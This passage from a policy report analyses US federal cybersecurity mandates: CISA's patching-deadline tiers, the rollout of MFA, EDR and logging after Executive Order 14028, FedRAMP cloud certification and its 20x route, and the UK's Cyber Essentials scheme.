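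If the new timelines had been in force during the six days before the listing, an agency with an exposed PHP server would have had to start work as soon as it found the flaws, without waiting for CISA. Its deadline would have depended on one disputed rating. An attacker who can run code remotely probably has total control, so the agency would have had three days if attackers could automate the attack and 14 if they could not. For most of that week, experts doubted that a reliable attack existed, and two security companies announced successful exploitation and then retracted their claims. Several researchers had found working methods by the Sunday. CISA's catalogue rules avoid some of this uncertainty because they count attempted as well as successful attacks as exploitation, and companies had reported thousands of failed attempts.

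There is little public evidence on whether agencies met these deadlines. The reports on Ivanti and PHP give the due dates but not how many agencies finished on time, and Greig found it unclear how many federal systems use PHP. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 42 million internet-facing PHP services worldwide and found that owners had patched more than 10 million of them since 21 October. That is about a quarter in six days, which is fast compared with the Bitsight study's findings, but the figure isn't limited to federal agencies and predates their deadline. CISA's dashboard should hold better data on agencies.

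### Whether agencies can patch in three days

CISA applied the four questions to the flaws at one large agency before it issued the directive. Only 1% of them fell into the three-day tier, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Tenable. That leaves a little under 40% for the 14-day and 60-day tiers combined. Other agencies may have more equipment facing the internet, so their shares could differ, though AFCEA's article gives the figures as if they described agencies in general.

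One per cent can still be a lot of work. The figure counts instances, so a flaw on 300 machines counts 300 times. A hypothetical agency with 500,000 open instances would have 5,000 to fix within three days. The share is also much higher among newly listed flaws, which arrive without warning. Four of the first five got three-day deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expected such deadlines to be frequent and, in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, doubted that they could be met across more than a hundred agencies.

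Agencies' record under the older orders supports Beardsley. In the best years of BOD 15-01, agencies took a median of six days to fix a critical flaw, twice the new limit. In Bitsight's 2023 scans, they met only 53.6% of one-week deadlines for critical listed flaws. Agencies will probably miss many three-day deadlines unless they change how they patch, for example by approving emergency updates in advance.

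Butera was confident that agencies could meet the three-day deadline. CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought they could manage three, and it had discussed the limits with a few of them beforehand. Butera also pointed to the 180-day run-up and offered CISA's help with checking for break-ins. But AFCEA noted that civilian agencies had suffered severe cuts to budgets and staff under President Trump. The directive gives the remaining staff more work at short notice, and CISA's help will matter more if they struggle.

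CISA is itself a civilian agency, and the procedure depends heavily on its own staff. They have to keep the catalogue current, rate flaws for automation and impact, and assist agencies that find an intruder. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, found that only 45.8% of catalogued software flaws had the published ratings the procedure needs. For the rest, an agency has to make its own assessment, which takes time and may lead two agencies to different deadlines for the same flaw. (FedRAMP's rules for cloud suppliers avoid some of this work by assuming that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence otherwise.)

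CISA also has trouble seeing which systems agencies have. Many agencies had blocked the internet addresses from which it scans their systems, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), and the directive requires them to remove the blocks immediately. They must also confirm their internet-facing addresses and domain names every quarter. By December they need a process that continuously identifies and labels every system reachable from outside. Without that process, an agency cannot reliably tell which systems are exposed, and a forgotten server could get a 60-day patch deadline instead of a three-day one.

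### More flaws than people can fix

Patching was getting worse before the directive came out. According to Sistany, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that the share of KEV-listed flaws that were fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, the share that organisations had not touched at all rose from 12% to 16%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers are known to use these flaws, so the decline cannot be explained by organisations sensibly ignoring harmless ones.

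Slower work does not seem to be the cause. Qualys, which supplied much of Verizon's data, found that its customers' median time from detecting an instance of a listed flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, even as the number of instances they had to deal with grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Verizon's figure is longer, at 43 days, presumably because an organisation can close most instances of a flaw quickly and still take weeks to reach the last machine. The nine-day figure also leaves out instances that nobody closed.

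If Verizon's percentages applied to Qualys's instances, organisations fixed about 112 million instances in the earlier year and 137 million in the later one. They fixed 22% more but still fell behind, because the number of instances to fix had grown by 78%. These totals are only illustrative, since Verizon may count flaws differently. Between 60% and 70% of listed flaws were still open after seven days, regardless of how mature an organisation's security programme was.

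If staff are already working at capacity, a shorter deadline mostly changes what they fix first. CISA accepts this, and Butera presented the deferral tier as a way to free up time for urgent patches. The tier may free less time than the 60% figure suggests, because it only covers flaws that are unlisted and unexposed, and neither BOD 19-02 nor BOD 22-01 set a deadline for those. An agency saves time only if it was already patching them promptly under its own policy or another rule. The directive also adds a 60-day limit for internal flaws that attackers can exploit automatically, which had no deadline under either order.

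### Permission to wait

Sistany, an independent researcher in Ottawa, objects that the directive makes it policy to leave some known flaws unfixed. Organisations have always done this because they ran out of time, but now a binding federal order allows agencies to leave a whole class of flaws with no deadline. Agencies have to act only at the next upgrade, which "may or may not arrive". The Australian health agency in the first section was still running servers from 2008, and a flaw deferred until the next upgrade of a machine like that could stay open for a decade.

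The charge is partly unfair, since CISA previously set no deadline for these flaws, and even a weak obligation to fix them at the next upgrade is more than the older directives required. Still, an official category changes behaviour. A security manager who once had to defend leaving a flaw open can now point to the table, and anyone asking for money to fix it sooner will find it harder to get.

Sistany also objects to the order in which the table ranks flaws. CISA's method relies on exposure, automation and KEV status, which all indicate how likely an outsider is to find and use a flaw. This made good sense when finding flaws took scarce experts, but AI makes searching easier, so a flaw that is hard to find today can be easy to find next year. The flaws most likely to be ranked last include deep design errors in internal systems, such as a server that trusts another server when it should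 not. These are expensive to fix and can be very useful to an intruder. Because the criteria are public, attackers can also work out roughly where agencies will have left such flaws unfixed.

Patching exposed systems first makes sense because an intruder has to get inside the network before using a flaw in an unexposed one. But intruders do get inside, with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw, and look for a way to take over more of the network. The invented personnel database would then be an attractive target. Sistany gives no count of attacks that used deferred flaws, so the size of the risk is unknown. CISA could measure it by recording the tier of every flaw exploited in a break-in at an agency.

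Even so, Sistany thinks CISA is right to prioritise, and the figures from Verizon and Qualys support that view. Organisations fully fix only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers are already using, so an order to fix everything promptly would mostly lead to missed deadlines, and staff would spend hours on harmless flaws while dangerous ones stayed open. A better criticism is that the lowest tier has no final deadline. CISA could keep the same priorities but set a maximum age, perhaps two years, for any deferred flaw. After that, the affected agency would have to fix the flaw, isolate the system or explain in writing why it could do neither.

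## Ordering a change that takes years: MFA, endpoint detection and logging after Executive Order 14028

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, after intruders broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and through it reached the systems of thousands of customers. The order required federal agencies to buy, install and staff defences that many of them lacked, whereas CISA's patching directives mostly required them to repair equipment they already had. The order therefore tests whether a deadline can also speed up work that takes years.

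### What agencies had to do, and by when

The order gave every civilian agency 180 days, until November 2021, to adopt MFA and encrypt data in storage and in transit, according to the text hosted by Cyber Policy Portal, an online collection of policy documents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, pointed out that agencies also had to report progress every 60 days until they finished. The order did not specify what share of logins had to use MFA to count as adoption.

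OMB filled in most of the detail through memoranda:

- **M-21-31** (August 2021) covered logging. OMB's *M-21-31* defined four tiers. An agency at tier 1 keeps all the most critical logs, at tier 2 it adds those of intermediate importance, and at tier 3 it keeps every required log. Anything short of tier 1 is tier 0, "not effective". Agencies had to reach tier 1 by August 2022, tier 2 by February 2023 and tier 3 by August 2023.
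- **M-22-01** (October 2021) covered EDR. Agencies had to identify the gaps in their coverage and give CISA access to their tools. OMB added a numerical target in December 2022, which was EDR on 80% of government-issued equipment by the end of September 2023.
- **M-22-09** (January 2022) set the government's zero trust strategy. Under zero trust, a system checks each user and device at every request and does not trust anyone merely for being inside the network. The strategy calls for phishing-resistant MFA, such as a smart card or hardware key, which a fake login page cannot trick a user into giving away. Its goals fell due at the end of September 2024.

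The table lists these deadlines beside the published measurements. "Major agencies" are the 23 large civilian departments and agencies named in a 1990 law on financial management.

| Date | MFA | EDR | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Due | | |
| May 2022 | Complete at 13 agencies | | |
| August 2022 | | | Tier 1 due |
| August 2023 | | 16 of 23 major agencies at 80% or more | Tier 3 due; 3 of 23 major agencies there |
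| September 2023 | | 80% due; 76 agencies of all sizes there | |
| Late 2023 | Ten major agencies report gains in phishing-resistant MFA | 92% average coverage at major agencies | Five major agencies have advanced logging on their most important systems |
| September 2024 | Phishing-resistant MFA due | | |
| March 2025 | | CISA has full access to the tools of 5 major agencies | |
| May 2026 | | | 19 major agencies have yet to prove compliance; OMB replaces the tiers |

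### MFA had the earliest deadline and has the thinnest record

Many agencies missed the MFA deadline. At a House hearing a year after the order and six months after the deadline, committee members complained that only 13 agencies out of dozens had fully deployed MFA, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

The public figures then become vaguer. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024), which covers the 2023 financial year, describes "notable progress" in adding MFA to individual applications but gives no percentage. A White House summary of the position in late 2023, also hosted by Cyber Policy Portal, counts ten major agencies with gains in phishing-resistant MFA. In December 2024, OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) stated that 52% of major agencies (presumably 12 of 23) had completed more than 90% of the order's milestones, which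 cover much more than MFA. None of these sources gives the share of federal logins that required a second factor at the September 2024 deadline.

Some independent evidence suggests that weak logins outlasted the first deadline. CISA's 37 assessments of the government's most important systems in fiscal year 2023 reported 349 weaknesses. The third most common kind, a consistent finding since 2017, was a way around the login, such as a weak password or a reused administrator password. The assessments did not measure MFA directly, but a reused password is much less useful to an attacker when the system also requires a smart card.

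Old applications probably explain much of the delay. Each application has its own login, which staff have to change or connect to a central identity service that checks the second factor. On a modern application, this may only require changing settings. A 25-year-old payroll system that accepts only a username and password may need new code, a gateway in front of it or a complete replacement, and staff have to test any of these without stopping the payroll.

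OMB does not break down the MFA delays by cause, so the evidence for this is indirect. Software that its maker no longer supported was the second most common weakness in the same 37 assessments. OMB set up a group in 2022 to help agencies deploy modern authentication, and added a second intake in 2023. The group would help agencies that did not know how to connect an application, but not those whose applications could not be connected.

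### EDR had money before it had a deadline

EDR spread much faster. All 23 major agencies had chosen a tool by March 2023, and 16 of them had covered at least 80% of their endpoints (computers, servers and phones) by August, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). By the end of September, 76 agencies, roughly three quarters of all civilian agencies, had reached 80%. Average coverage at the major agencies was 92% by late 2023, according to the White House.

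Congress had funded much of this two months before the order. In March 2021 it gave CISA $650 million for cybersecurity, and CISA set aside $257 million of that for EDR and for its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme, which supplies agencies with monitoring tools and dashboards. The money let CISA buy in bulk, and by September 2023 it had bought 1.2 million EDR licences and installed more than 750,000 of them at 54 agencies. Of the 76 agencies that reached 80%, 36 did so with CISA's help and 40 on their own.

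EDR is also easier to install than MFA, because staff can push the same program to thousands of laptops from one console, usually without altering the applications on them. Even so, up to 450,000 of the licences CISA had bought had still not been installed, so central purchasing removed only part of the delay.

It is hard to say how much of this the order caused. Some agencies already had good coverage in 2021, and OMB didn't publish a starting level. It also didn't publish a comparison with organisations outside government, many of which were buying EDR in the same years. The evidence is weaker than for the 2017 email directive, because Agari had counted federal domains before that directive's first deadline.

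The 80% target was also lenient. OMB announced it 14 months after the EDR memorandum, when agencies had already assessed their gaps and CISA was already buying licences, so it could pick a figure that most agencies had a fair chance of reaching. The logging tiers, by contrast, came with deadlines before anyone had tried to meet them. Comparing the two success rates therefore makes EDR look somewhat more successful than it was.

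Agencies have been much slower to give CISA access to their EDR tools than to install them. CISA needs that access to hunt for the same intruder across the whole government. In March 2025 only five major agencies had fully connected and another five had partly connected, according to GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025). CISA told GAO that agencies had to be willing, and DHS confirmed that CISA had no authority to compel them. Agencies may have been slower to share access because it mainly helps everyone else, whereas installing EDR helps the agency that does it.

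DHS pays to install CDM tools, but each agency then pays to run them. Fifteen of the 23 major agencies told GAO that these running costs were a problem, and 13 said the costs were rising. An agency that lets its licences lapse would lose coverage it has already reported.

### Seventeen of 23 agencies missed even the first logging tier

The logging requirement set a final deadline of August 2023 for all major agencies to reach tier 3. GAO's December 2023 audit found that only three had done so by then. None was at tier 2, three were at tier 1 and 17 were at tier 0, so most agencies had not met the tier 1 standard, which had been due a year earlier.

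Officials gave GAO several reasons, which overlap:

- Seventeen agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources. One estimated that it would need more than nine years, or else enough extra money to hire contractors.
- Seventeen needed more storage. One was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have to collect 70 to comply.
- Twelve had gaps in their technology or complications such as old systems.
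- Eight were short of staff for the work. One official expected to need a team three times the size.

The storage figures show why logging is awkward to mandate. The agency with 7 terabytes of logs a day keeps them for a year, so it stores about 2.6 petabytes. At 70 terabytes a day it would store nearly 26 petabytes and pay for that storage every year. EDR also has running costs, but adding an endpoint usually means paying for one more licence. Under the logging memorandum, agencies had to record more kinds of event on the same machines and then find people to interpret the records.

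Officials told GAO that the two-year timetable for logging made it difficult to secure funds for staff, licences and tools. Agencies normally send OMB their budget requests in the autumn for the financial year that starts the following October, so an agency that asked for logging money straight after the August 2021 memorandum could have expected it in October 2022 at the earliest. By then the tier 1 deadline had passed, and the tier 3 deadline was less than 11 months away.

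Officials at two of the three agencies that succeeded, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Department of Agriculture, credited work that predated the memorandum, so the order may have added little there. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited better licences and close cooperation with the supplier of its log-analysis software.

The tiers were all or nothing, so one system that fell short kept a whole agency at tier 0. The 17 agencies at tier 0 could therefore still have been keeping logs. One official told GAO that his agency had met 98% of the tier 1 requirements but was still at tier 0, the same rating as an agency that had done nothing. OMB reported better log collection and storage in 2023, which is compatible with GAO's count, but the tiers could not show how much better.

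Agencies had central help with logging early on, but it was mostly advice. CISA held a workshop on the requirements in September 2021, a month after the memorandum, and another in December 2022, when it also released guidance, according to GAO. OMB helped agencies with budgeting. Agencies got free advanced logs only after the last deadline. CISA and Microsoft tested them at a handful of agencies in 2024 and later offered them to all, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). By contrast, CISA was buying EDR licences well before OMB set a target for EDR.

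GAO had recommended that 19 agencies finish implementing the requirements. In May 2026, nearly three years after the deadline, GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open because none of the agencies had supplied enough evidence to close them. Some may have been close to finishing.

### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026 OMB withdrew the logging memorandum. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), wrote that the old memorandum had improved basic capabilities, but that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility", had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Vought serves a different president from the one who ordered the change, and he promises in the new memorandum to minimise red tape, so some criticism of the old rule was to be expected. But the agencies' own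 complaints from 2023 support his criticism.

The new deadlines run from the day CISA publishes a technical guide, which was due within 90 days. Agencies then have 120 days to reach level 1 of a new scale, 180 days for level 2 and 320 days for level 3. If CISA published the guide on the last permitted day, 20 August 2026, level 3 is due in early July 2027, almost four years after the original tier 3 deadline.

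OMB has fixed the worst fault of the old measure by having agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level. The agency at 98% would now get credit for nearly all of its work, although the weakest element within a single system still determines that system's level.

The new scale also has gaps. Level 3 requires an agency to have 90% of a system's equipment in a central inventory and to collect logs from 90% of the inventoried equipment. An agency can therefore pass with logs from 81% of the system's equipment (90% × 90%). At level 1, the thresholds are 70% and 50%, so logs from 35% are enough.

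The memorandum is also inconsistent about log storage. Its minimum requirements include six months of logs that staff can search immediately, but level 3 requires only three months, and level 4, which requires six, has no deadline. An agency could meet every deadline and still fall below the stated minimum, and an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) will have to decide which rule applies.

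The new approach lets agencies concentrate on the logs that seem most useful, but an investigator may later need one that an agency didn't keep. GovCIO Media's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reported a warning that moving too quickly in this direction could create blind spots. Few agencies were keeping everything under the old rule either, however, so the new approach should be compared with what they actually collected.

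### What "implemented" can mean

An agency's MFA percentage depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and 20 applications with 10,000 accounts between them. All the staff use a smart card to log in to their laptops. Eighteen of the applications also require a second factor. The other two are old, accept a password alone and hold 4,000 of the accounts, many belonging to former staff and contractors.

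| What the agency counts (invented figures) | Share with MFA |
|---|---|
| Users who have a second factor | 100% |
| Applications that demand one | 90% |
| Accounts that a password alone cannot open | 60% |

All three figures are true, so an agency that wants to look good can report the most flattering one. Only the last one matters against an attacker with stolen passwords. OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Progress Report* measures whether agencies have enabled MFA on their systems, which is closest to the second row. Enabling MFA is also weaker than requiring it, because a system can offer MFA and still let people log in without it.

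EDR has a similar problem, because the 80% target applies to the endpoints an agency knows about. If an agency has 10,000 machines, knows of 8,000 and protects 6,400, it reports 80% but has covered 64%. Duplicate entries would lower the reported figure by inflating the inventory. Sixteen of the 23 major agencies told GAO in 2025 that they had trouble with their hardware inventories, such as the same device appearing twice.

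OMB has tried to reduce manual reporting by taking some figures directly from the CDM dashboards. But seven agencies said they had to correct the data by hand, and three of them did so every time.

Scores built from agencies' data also improved more than independent ratings did. OMB uses this data to score each major agency out of 100. Only one scored above 90 in the 2022 financial year, but 12 did in 2023, and the average rose to 87. Each agency's inspector general or an outside auditor must evaluate its security every year, as CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) explains. Those evaluators rated eight major agencies' programmes effective in 2022 and eight in 2023.

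Some of this difference is legitimate, because the evaluators judge whole programmes and an agency can install a lot of EDR without crossing their threshold. But anyone who saw only the first set of scores would think that federal security had changed far more than the evaluators found. The SBA, for example, was one of the three agencies at logging tier 3 in 2023, yet its inspector general's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* evaluation found that it had not consistently carried out its own security policies and fell short of an effective rating.

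### What survived the change of president

Just before leaving office in January 2025, Biden signed EO 14144 (Federal Register, 2025). It built on the 2021 order, with more attention to software suppliers, cloud services and the security of federal communications and identity systems. That same month, OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) still described agencies' progress in terms of the 2021 order and the zero trust strategy.

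President Trump amended this framework in June 2025 with EO 14306. According to *Executive Order 14028*, a guide from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, the amendments removed software attestation and reporting duties that Biden had added in January but left the core of the 2021 order in place, including zero trust. OMB went further in January 2026 and withdrew its 2022 memorandum on secure software, as Brown reported in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. It withdrew the logging memorandum in May.

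The requirement that agencies had most conspicuously failed to meet was among those OMB dropped, while MFA and EDR remained policy. The dropped requirement had real faults, so its removal doesn't show that agencies can get rid of a rule by ignoring it. But an agency that spent heavily to reach tier 3 by 2023 did work that OMB later decided most agencies didn't need to do, and its managers may be slower to act on the next ambitious deadline.

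### Setting a deadline for work on this scale

Anyone who wants a new defence in place across many organisations should probably start with the date the money arrives. For EDR, CISA had funds before the order existed. For logging, most agencies would have had to wait over a year to get money through the normal budget, and the deadlines did not allow for that. A deadline of "18 months after funding" would have been more realistic and might well have produced the logs sooner, though it sounds less urgent than a fixed date. The money also has to cover the years after installation, particularly for a control whose costs grow with the amount of data.

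An inventory comes next, because an organisation cannot tell whether it has covered 90% of its machines without knowing how many it has. The body setting the rule could give organisations a few months to list their equipment and applications and mark the ones that cannot support the new defence. For MFA, that list would have identified the old payroll systems in 2021, and agencies could have started fixing or replacing them while they switched on MFA everywhere else. The list would also have given OMB a reason to set two dates, an early one for applications that needed only a settings change and a later one for the rest.

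The measure of progress and a published starting figure need to be in place before the work begins. For MFA, a good measure would be the share of active accounts that cannot be opened with a password alone, with administrators' accounts reported separately. The measure should give credit for partial progress, and an outsider should be able to check a sample.

Judged this way, the 2026 logging memorandum is a clear improvement in inventory and measurement, but it announces no new funding, and its last deadline comes less than a year after CISA's guide. Agencies that already log most of their systems should meet that deadline. Those that told GAO in 2023 that they lacked storage and staff will probably miss this deadline too, unless being required to keep less log data has saved them enough to pay for the storage and staff they still need.

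## Requiring security certificates from government suppliers: FedRAMP and Cyber Essentials

A government can refuse to buy from a private company that doesn't patch its servers, even though it can't order the company to patch them the way CISA orders an agency. It often does this by requiring a certificate. The government sets out its security requirements once, assessors check firms against them, and officials choose among the firms that pass. A supplier may also have to account for the outside products it relies on, which extends the requirements to companies that have never sold to a government.

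A government has to decide how hard its certificate should be to get. Suppose it has 1,000 suppliers, each holding an equal share of its data. A demanding certificate cuts a supplier's risk of a serious breach by 60%, but only 50 suppliers can get it. A basic one cuts the risk by 20%, and 800 can get it. The demanding certificate then lowers the total risk by 3% and the basic one by 16%. But if those 50 suppliers hold 90% of the data, the demanding certificate lowers the total risk by 54% and the basic one by at most 20%.

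The US government requires a demanding security certificate for cloud services, meaning software and computing power that a supplier runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. The UK government requires a basic certificate, but from a much wider range of suppliers.

### How a cloud service gets through the US gate

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) dates from 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The General Services Administration runs it. Its traditional route is known as Rev5, after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls, and works roughly like this:

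1. The provider finds an agency willing to sponsor it.
2. It puts the required controls in place and describes them in a long security plan.
3. An independent assessor tests the service and reports the results.
4. The sponsoring agency reviews the evidence and, if it accepts the remaining risk, grants an "authorisation to operate".
5. FedRAMP reviews the same evidence and lists the service in its marketplace, so other agencies can reuse the work.
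6. The provider keeps scanning for flaws, traditionally once a month, and undergoes regular reassessment.

FedRAMP also used to call its own approval an authorisation. In 2026 it switched to "certification" to avoid confusion with step 4, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with classes B, C and D, and added an entry-level class A for providers that plan to move to a higher class.

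FedRAMP authorisation is expensive. Thirteen providers told GAO that their first authorisation had cost between $300,000 and $3.7 million, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO report details FedRAMP ATO challenges and costs* (2024). Together they spent $12.4 million, an average of about $950,000 each. A small company with $500,000 a year in revenue from one agency and a 20% profit margin would need more than nine years to recover the average cost.

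It was also slow. Before the recent reforms a final authorisation took over a year and sometimes nearly two, and FedRAMP (2025) counted little more than 350 authorised services in 13 years, or about 27 a year. Agencies could therefore reach a new product long after private customers had it. FedRAMP put ChatGPT on its list of AI services to review first in September 2025, almost three years after the public launch. (OpenAI also had to decide to apply, so the gate wasn't responsible for the whole delay.)

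### Agencies that went around the gate

Reuse let more agencies benefit from each review. GAO found that 24 large agencies increased their FedRAMP authorisations from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. Each agency's decision to use a service counts separately, so a product that five agencies approve counts five times. By April 2023 the number had risen by about another 60%, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

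But 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO in the earlier survey that they did not always use FedRAMP. One used 90 cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 used 157 between them. Adding these 247 services to the 926 authorisations suggests that roughly a fifth of the agencies' cloud services were unauthorised. Some agencies were still using unauthorised services in GAO's later review, and OMB had not fully acted on GAO's recommendation to monitor them.

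When certification takes a year or more, officials have a reason to look for a way around it. The services that bypass it may be safe, but the certificate has no effect on them, and a count of authorisations will leave them out.

FedRAMP approved one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products even though federal reviewers could not vouch for its security, Dudley and Burke (2026) reported for ProPublica in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*. In 2024 the reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for the product. Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protects sensitive data as the data moves between servers.

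The US government would struggle to do without Microsoft, so it could hardly threaten to stop buying its products. A start-up with the same gaps in its paperwork would probably have had to fill them before FedRAMP authorized it. If so, FedRAMP is strictest with the companies agencies need least, which is unfortunate because the dominant suppliers hold the most government data.

Certification also doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep monitoring a service afterwards. The trade journalist Edwards (2026) reported in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the SBA had not fully implemented continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

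### What the automated route changed

In March 2025 the General Services Administration announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route that relies on automated evidence. The older route, Rev5, checks a service at one point in time, mainly from filed paperwork. Under 20x, the provider has to keep proving its security through FedRAMP's "Key Security Indicators", which measure outcomes. For example, a provider might run a daily check that counts administrator accounts without MFA, where under Rev5 it might have written a paragraph about its login policy. The pilots also dropped the need for an agency sponsor, the first step of the older route.

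FedRAMP granted 49 authorisations in the 2024 financial year (MeriTalk, 2025) and 144 in 2025, when it also cleared its backlog, according to its own timeline. The General Services Administration estimated that an authorisation now took about five weeks, down from over a year (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025).

Very little of that improvement came through 20x, the automated route. The first 20x pilot produced only 12 authorisations by the end of the 2025 financial year, so at least 132 of the 144 must have come through Rev5. In June 2025 FedRAMP (2025) was already completing Rev5 reviews within 30 days of submission. The five-week figure therefore probably covers only the time an application spends with FedRAMP, and leaves out the months a provider spends building controls, hiring an assessor and persuading a sponsor. Clearing a backlog also gives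 a one-off boost to a year's total.

The automated route has grown more slowly:

| 20x stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First pilot, 2025 | 12 initial Low authorisations from 26 submissions |
| Second pilot, November 2025 to March 2026 | 8 initial Moderate authorisations from 14 submissions |
| Full certificates by 3 November 2026 | 7 in class A, 1 in class C, none in B or D |
| In progress on 3 November 2026 | Nearly 100 products |

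*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity received the first full class C certificate. FedRAMP noted that it took more than 17 months after announcing 20x to grant the first class A certificate. By then, agencies across the government were already using products with pilot certificates, including ChatGPT, but FedRAMP lacked data on how widely.

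The second pilot's higher pass rate is weak evidence that the process improved, because FedRAMP admitted only priority AI services, a few kinds of tool it particularly needed, and products that had passed the first pilot. Providers liked being free to choose their own evidence. Assessors were less comfortable, and FedRAMP (2026) acknowledged that assessors lacked clear guidance on how deeply to test. An automated check can run every hour and still test the wrong thing, so someone has to examine the check itself. Reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind each check and the provider had clearly defined what counted as a failure.

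FedRAMP now has to move the remaining services from its older certification route, Rev5, to the new one. On 1 December 2026 it announced plans to end all remaining Rev5 certificates. Most certified services qualified through Rev5, so the marketplace could shrink if their owners find the new route too much work.

### Bringing a deadline forward by ten months

FedRAMP has been much quicker to change the rules for services it has already certified. On 16 June 2026, six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04 with its three-day patching deadlines, FedRAMP published notice NTC-0014. The notice brought forward two sets of rules on how providers find, rate, report and fix flaws.

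| | Old plan | After NTC-0014 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules become mandatory | 1 June 2027 | 7 December 2026 | 176 days earlier (5.8 months) |
| Grace period ends | 1 January 2028 | 7 March 2027 | 300 days earlier (9.9 months) |
| Length of grace period | 214 days | 90 days | 124 days shorter |

During the grace period, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certificate under a corrective plan, and FedRAMP tells every agency about the plan. After 7 March, FedRAMP will revoke the certificates of services that still don't follow the rules.

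Most certified services had been scanning for flaws monthly, which is too infrequent to meet a three-day deadline. If a flaw appears the day after a scan, the provider may not find it for another four weeks. Agencies had orders to patch within days, so FedRAMP could hardly keep monthly scanning until 2028.

CISA's directive changed the date of an existing rule, and FedRAMP could move so fast because it had already done most of the work of making that rule. It had published the proposal for comment in mid-2025, used the resulting process in the 20x pilots from late that year, and let Rev5 providers try it from February to May 2026.

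Certificates also make it faster to change security requirements. A security clause in an ordinary contract normally changes only when the parties renew or renegotiate it, so a government with thousands of contracts might need years to update them all. A FedRAMP provider holds a single certificate and must keep meeting the program's requirements to retain it, so FedRAMP can change those requirements for all holders on the same day, whatever their contracts say.

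FedRAMP could also reach the providers, because it requires each one to keep a monitored security mailbox and tests it every quarter. In the spring of 2026, 80% responded, according to FedRAMP's *Testing readiness* (2026). In July, 652 services (99%) responded, and the ten that didn't were facing revocation (FedRAMP, 2026). The two rates may not be strictly comparable, because in July FedRAMP sent four more emails to those that hadn't responded and contacted their agency customers. Answering an email is also far easier than changing how a company finds and fixes flaws. Still, the July test gave providers good reason to believe FedRAMP would act on the March deadline.

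The 5.8 and 9.9 months are upper limits on the time the notice could save. A provider that would have switched in December 2026 anyway saves no time, and one that loses its certificate hasn't adopted the defence. FedRAMP is using its next mailbox test to ask providers about their progress, but it announced the start of that test on 3 December, four days before the rules become mandatory. Asking in September would have left time to help providers that were behind.

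The rules also give providers some discretion. A provider must fix KEV-listed flaws by CISA's deadlines unless it has valid technical reasons not to. A partial measure, such as cutting a flaw off from the internet, also removes the need for an urgent full fix. This flexibility is sensible for a service that thousands of customers depend on, but it can let providers judge themselves generously. *FedRAMP NTC-0014* (Rojas, 2026) reports critics' worry that firms will satisfy the reporting rules without becoming more secure. Rojas works for Coalfire, which advises cloud providers on these rules.

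### A basic certificate for everyone else

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to stop common, unsophisticated attacks. It asks for five things:

- firewalls between the organisation's devices and the internet
- secure configuration, such as changing default passwords and removing unused software
- control over who has an account and what each account can do
- protection against malware
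- prompt installation of security updates

At the basic level, the organisation answers a questionnaire about its systems, and a certification body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

Since October 2014, the UK's central government has required a Cyber Essentials certificate, or proof of equivalent controls, from suppliers bidding for certain contracts, mainly those involving personal or sensitive information. Any other organisation can apply for it voluntarily, and private buyers can require it from their own suppliers.

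Uptake was slow at first after the contract rule took effect. In January 2017, more than two years later, certification bodies issued fewer than 500 certificates, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*. In January 2023 they issued just under 3,500. If those months were typical, the yearly total rose from under 6,000 to about 42,000. These totals include renewals, so each is close to the number of organisations holding a certificate that year, not the number certified for the first time.

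The later growth is hard to attribute to the contract rule, which had already been in force for years. Bundled insurance, requests from private customers and growing worry about ransomware could all have contributed. Comparing firms that bid for the covered contracts with similar firms that didn't would help separate these causes.

The Record reported that just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate at the end of February 2024, which is about 0.6%. Most British businesses are one-person operations with few systems to protect, but even if three quarters of the 5 million are excluded, only about 2.5% of the rest were certified. Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI saw promise in the results for certified organisations but stressed how low take-up remained.

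### Does certification cut insurance claims by 92%?

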